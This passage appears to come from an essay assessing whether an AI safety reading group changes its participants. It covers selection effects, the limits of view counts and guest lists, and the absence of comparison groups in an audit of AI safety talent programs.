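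Better figures would show how many people the group reaches, but not how it affects them. People who spend an evening discussing an alignment paper are already unusually interested in the subject. If five of twenty regular participants later took jobs in AI safety, the group might have persuaded them, or they might have joined because they were already planning such a career. YouTube views are even harder to interpret, since a view can come from someone who stops after a minute or from a researcher who already knows the paper. The list of well-known guests doesn't show the group's effect either, because they had already done the work that made them worth inviting.

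To measure the group's effect, someone would need to know what similar people did without it. Much better-funded projects haven't managed this either. According to a summary of an audit of 17 AI safety talent programs, which the Effective Altruism Forum displays alongside *Stampy's AI Safety Info* (2023), none had published a comparison group or followed up the applicants it turned away. The programs that considered what participants would have done otherwise had just asked them. A comparison would be even harder for the reading group, because it lets anyone join and so has no rejected applicants to follow up.
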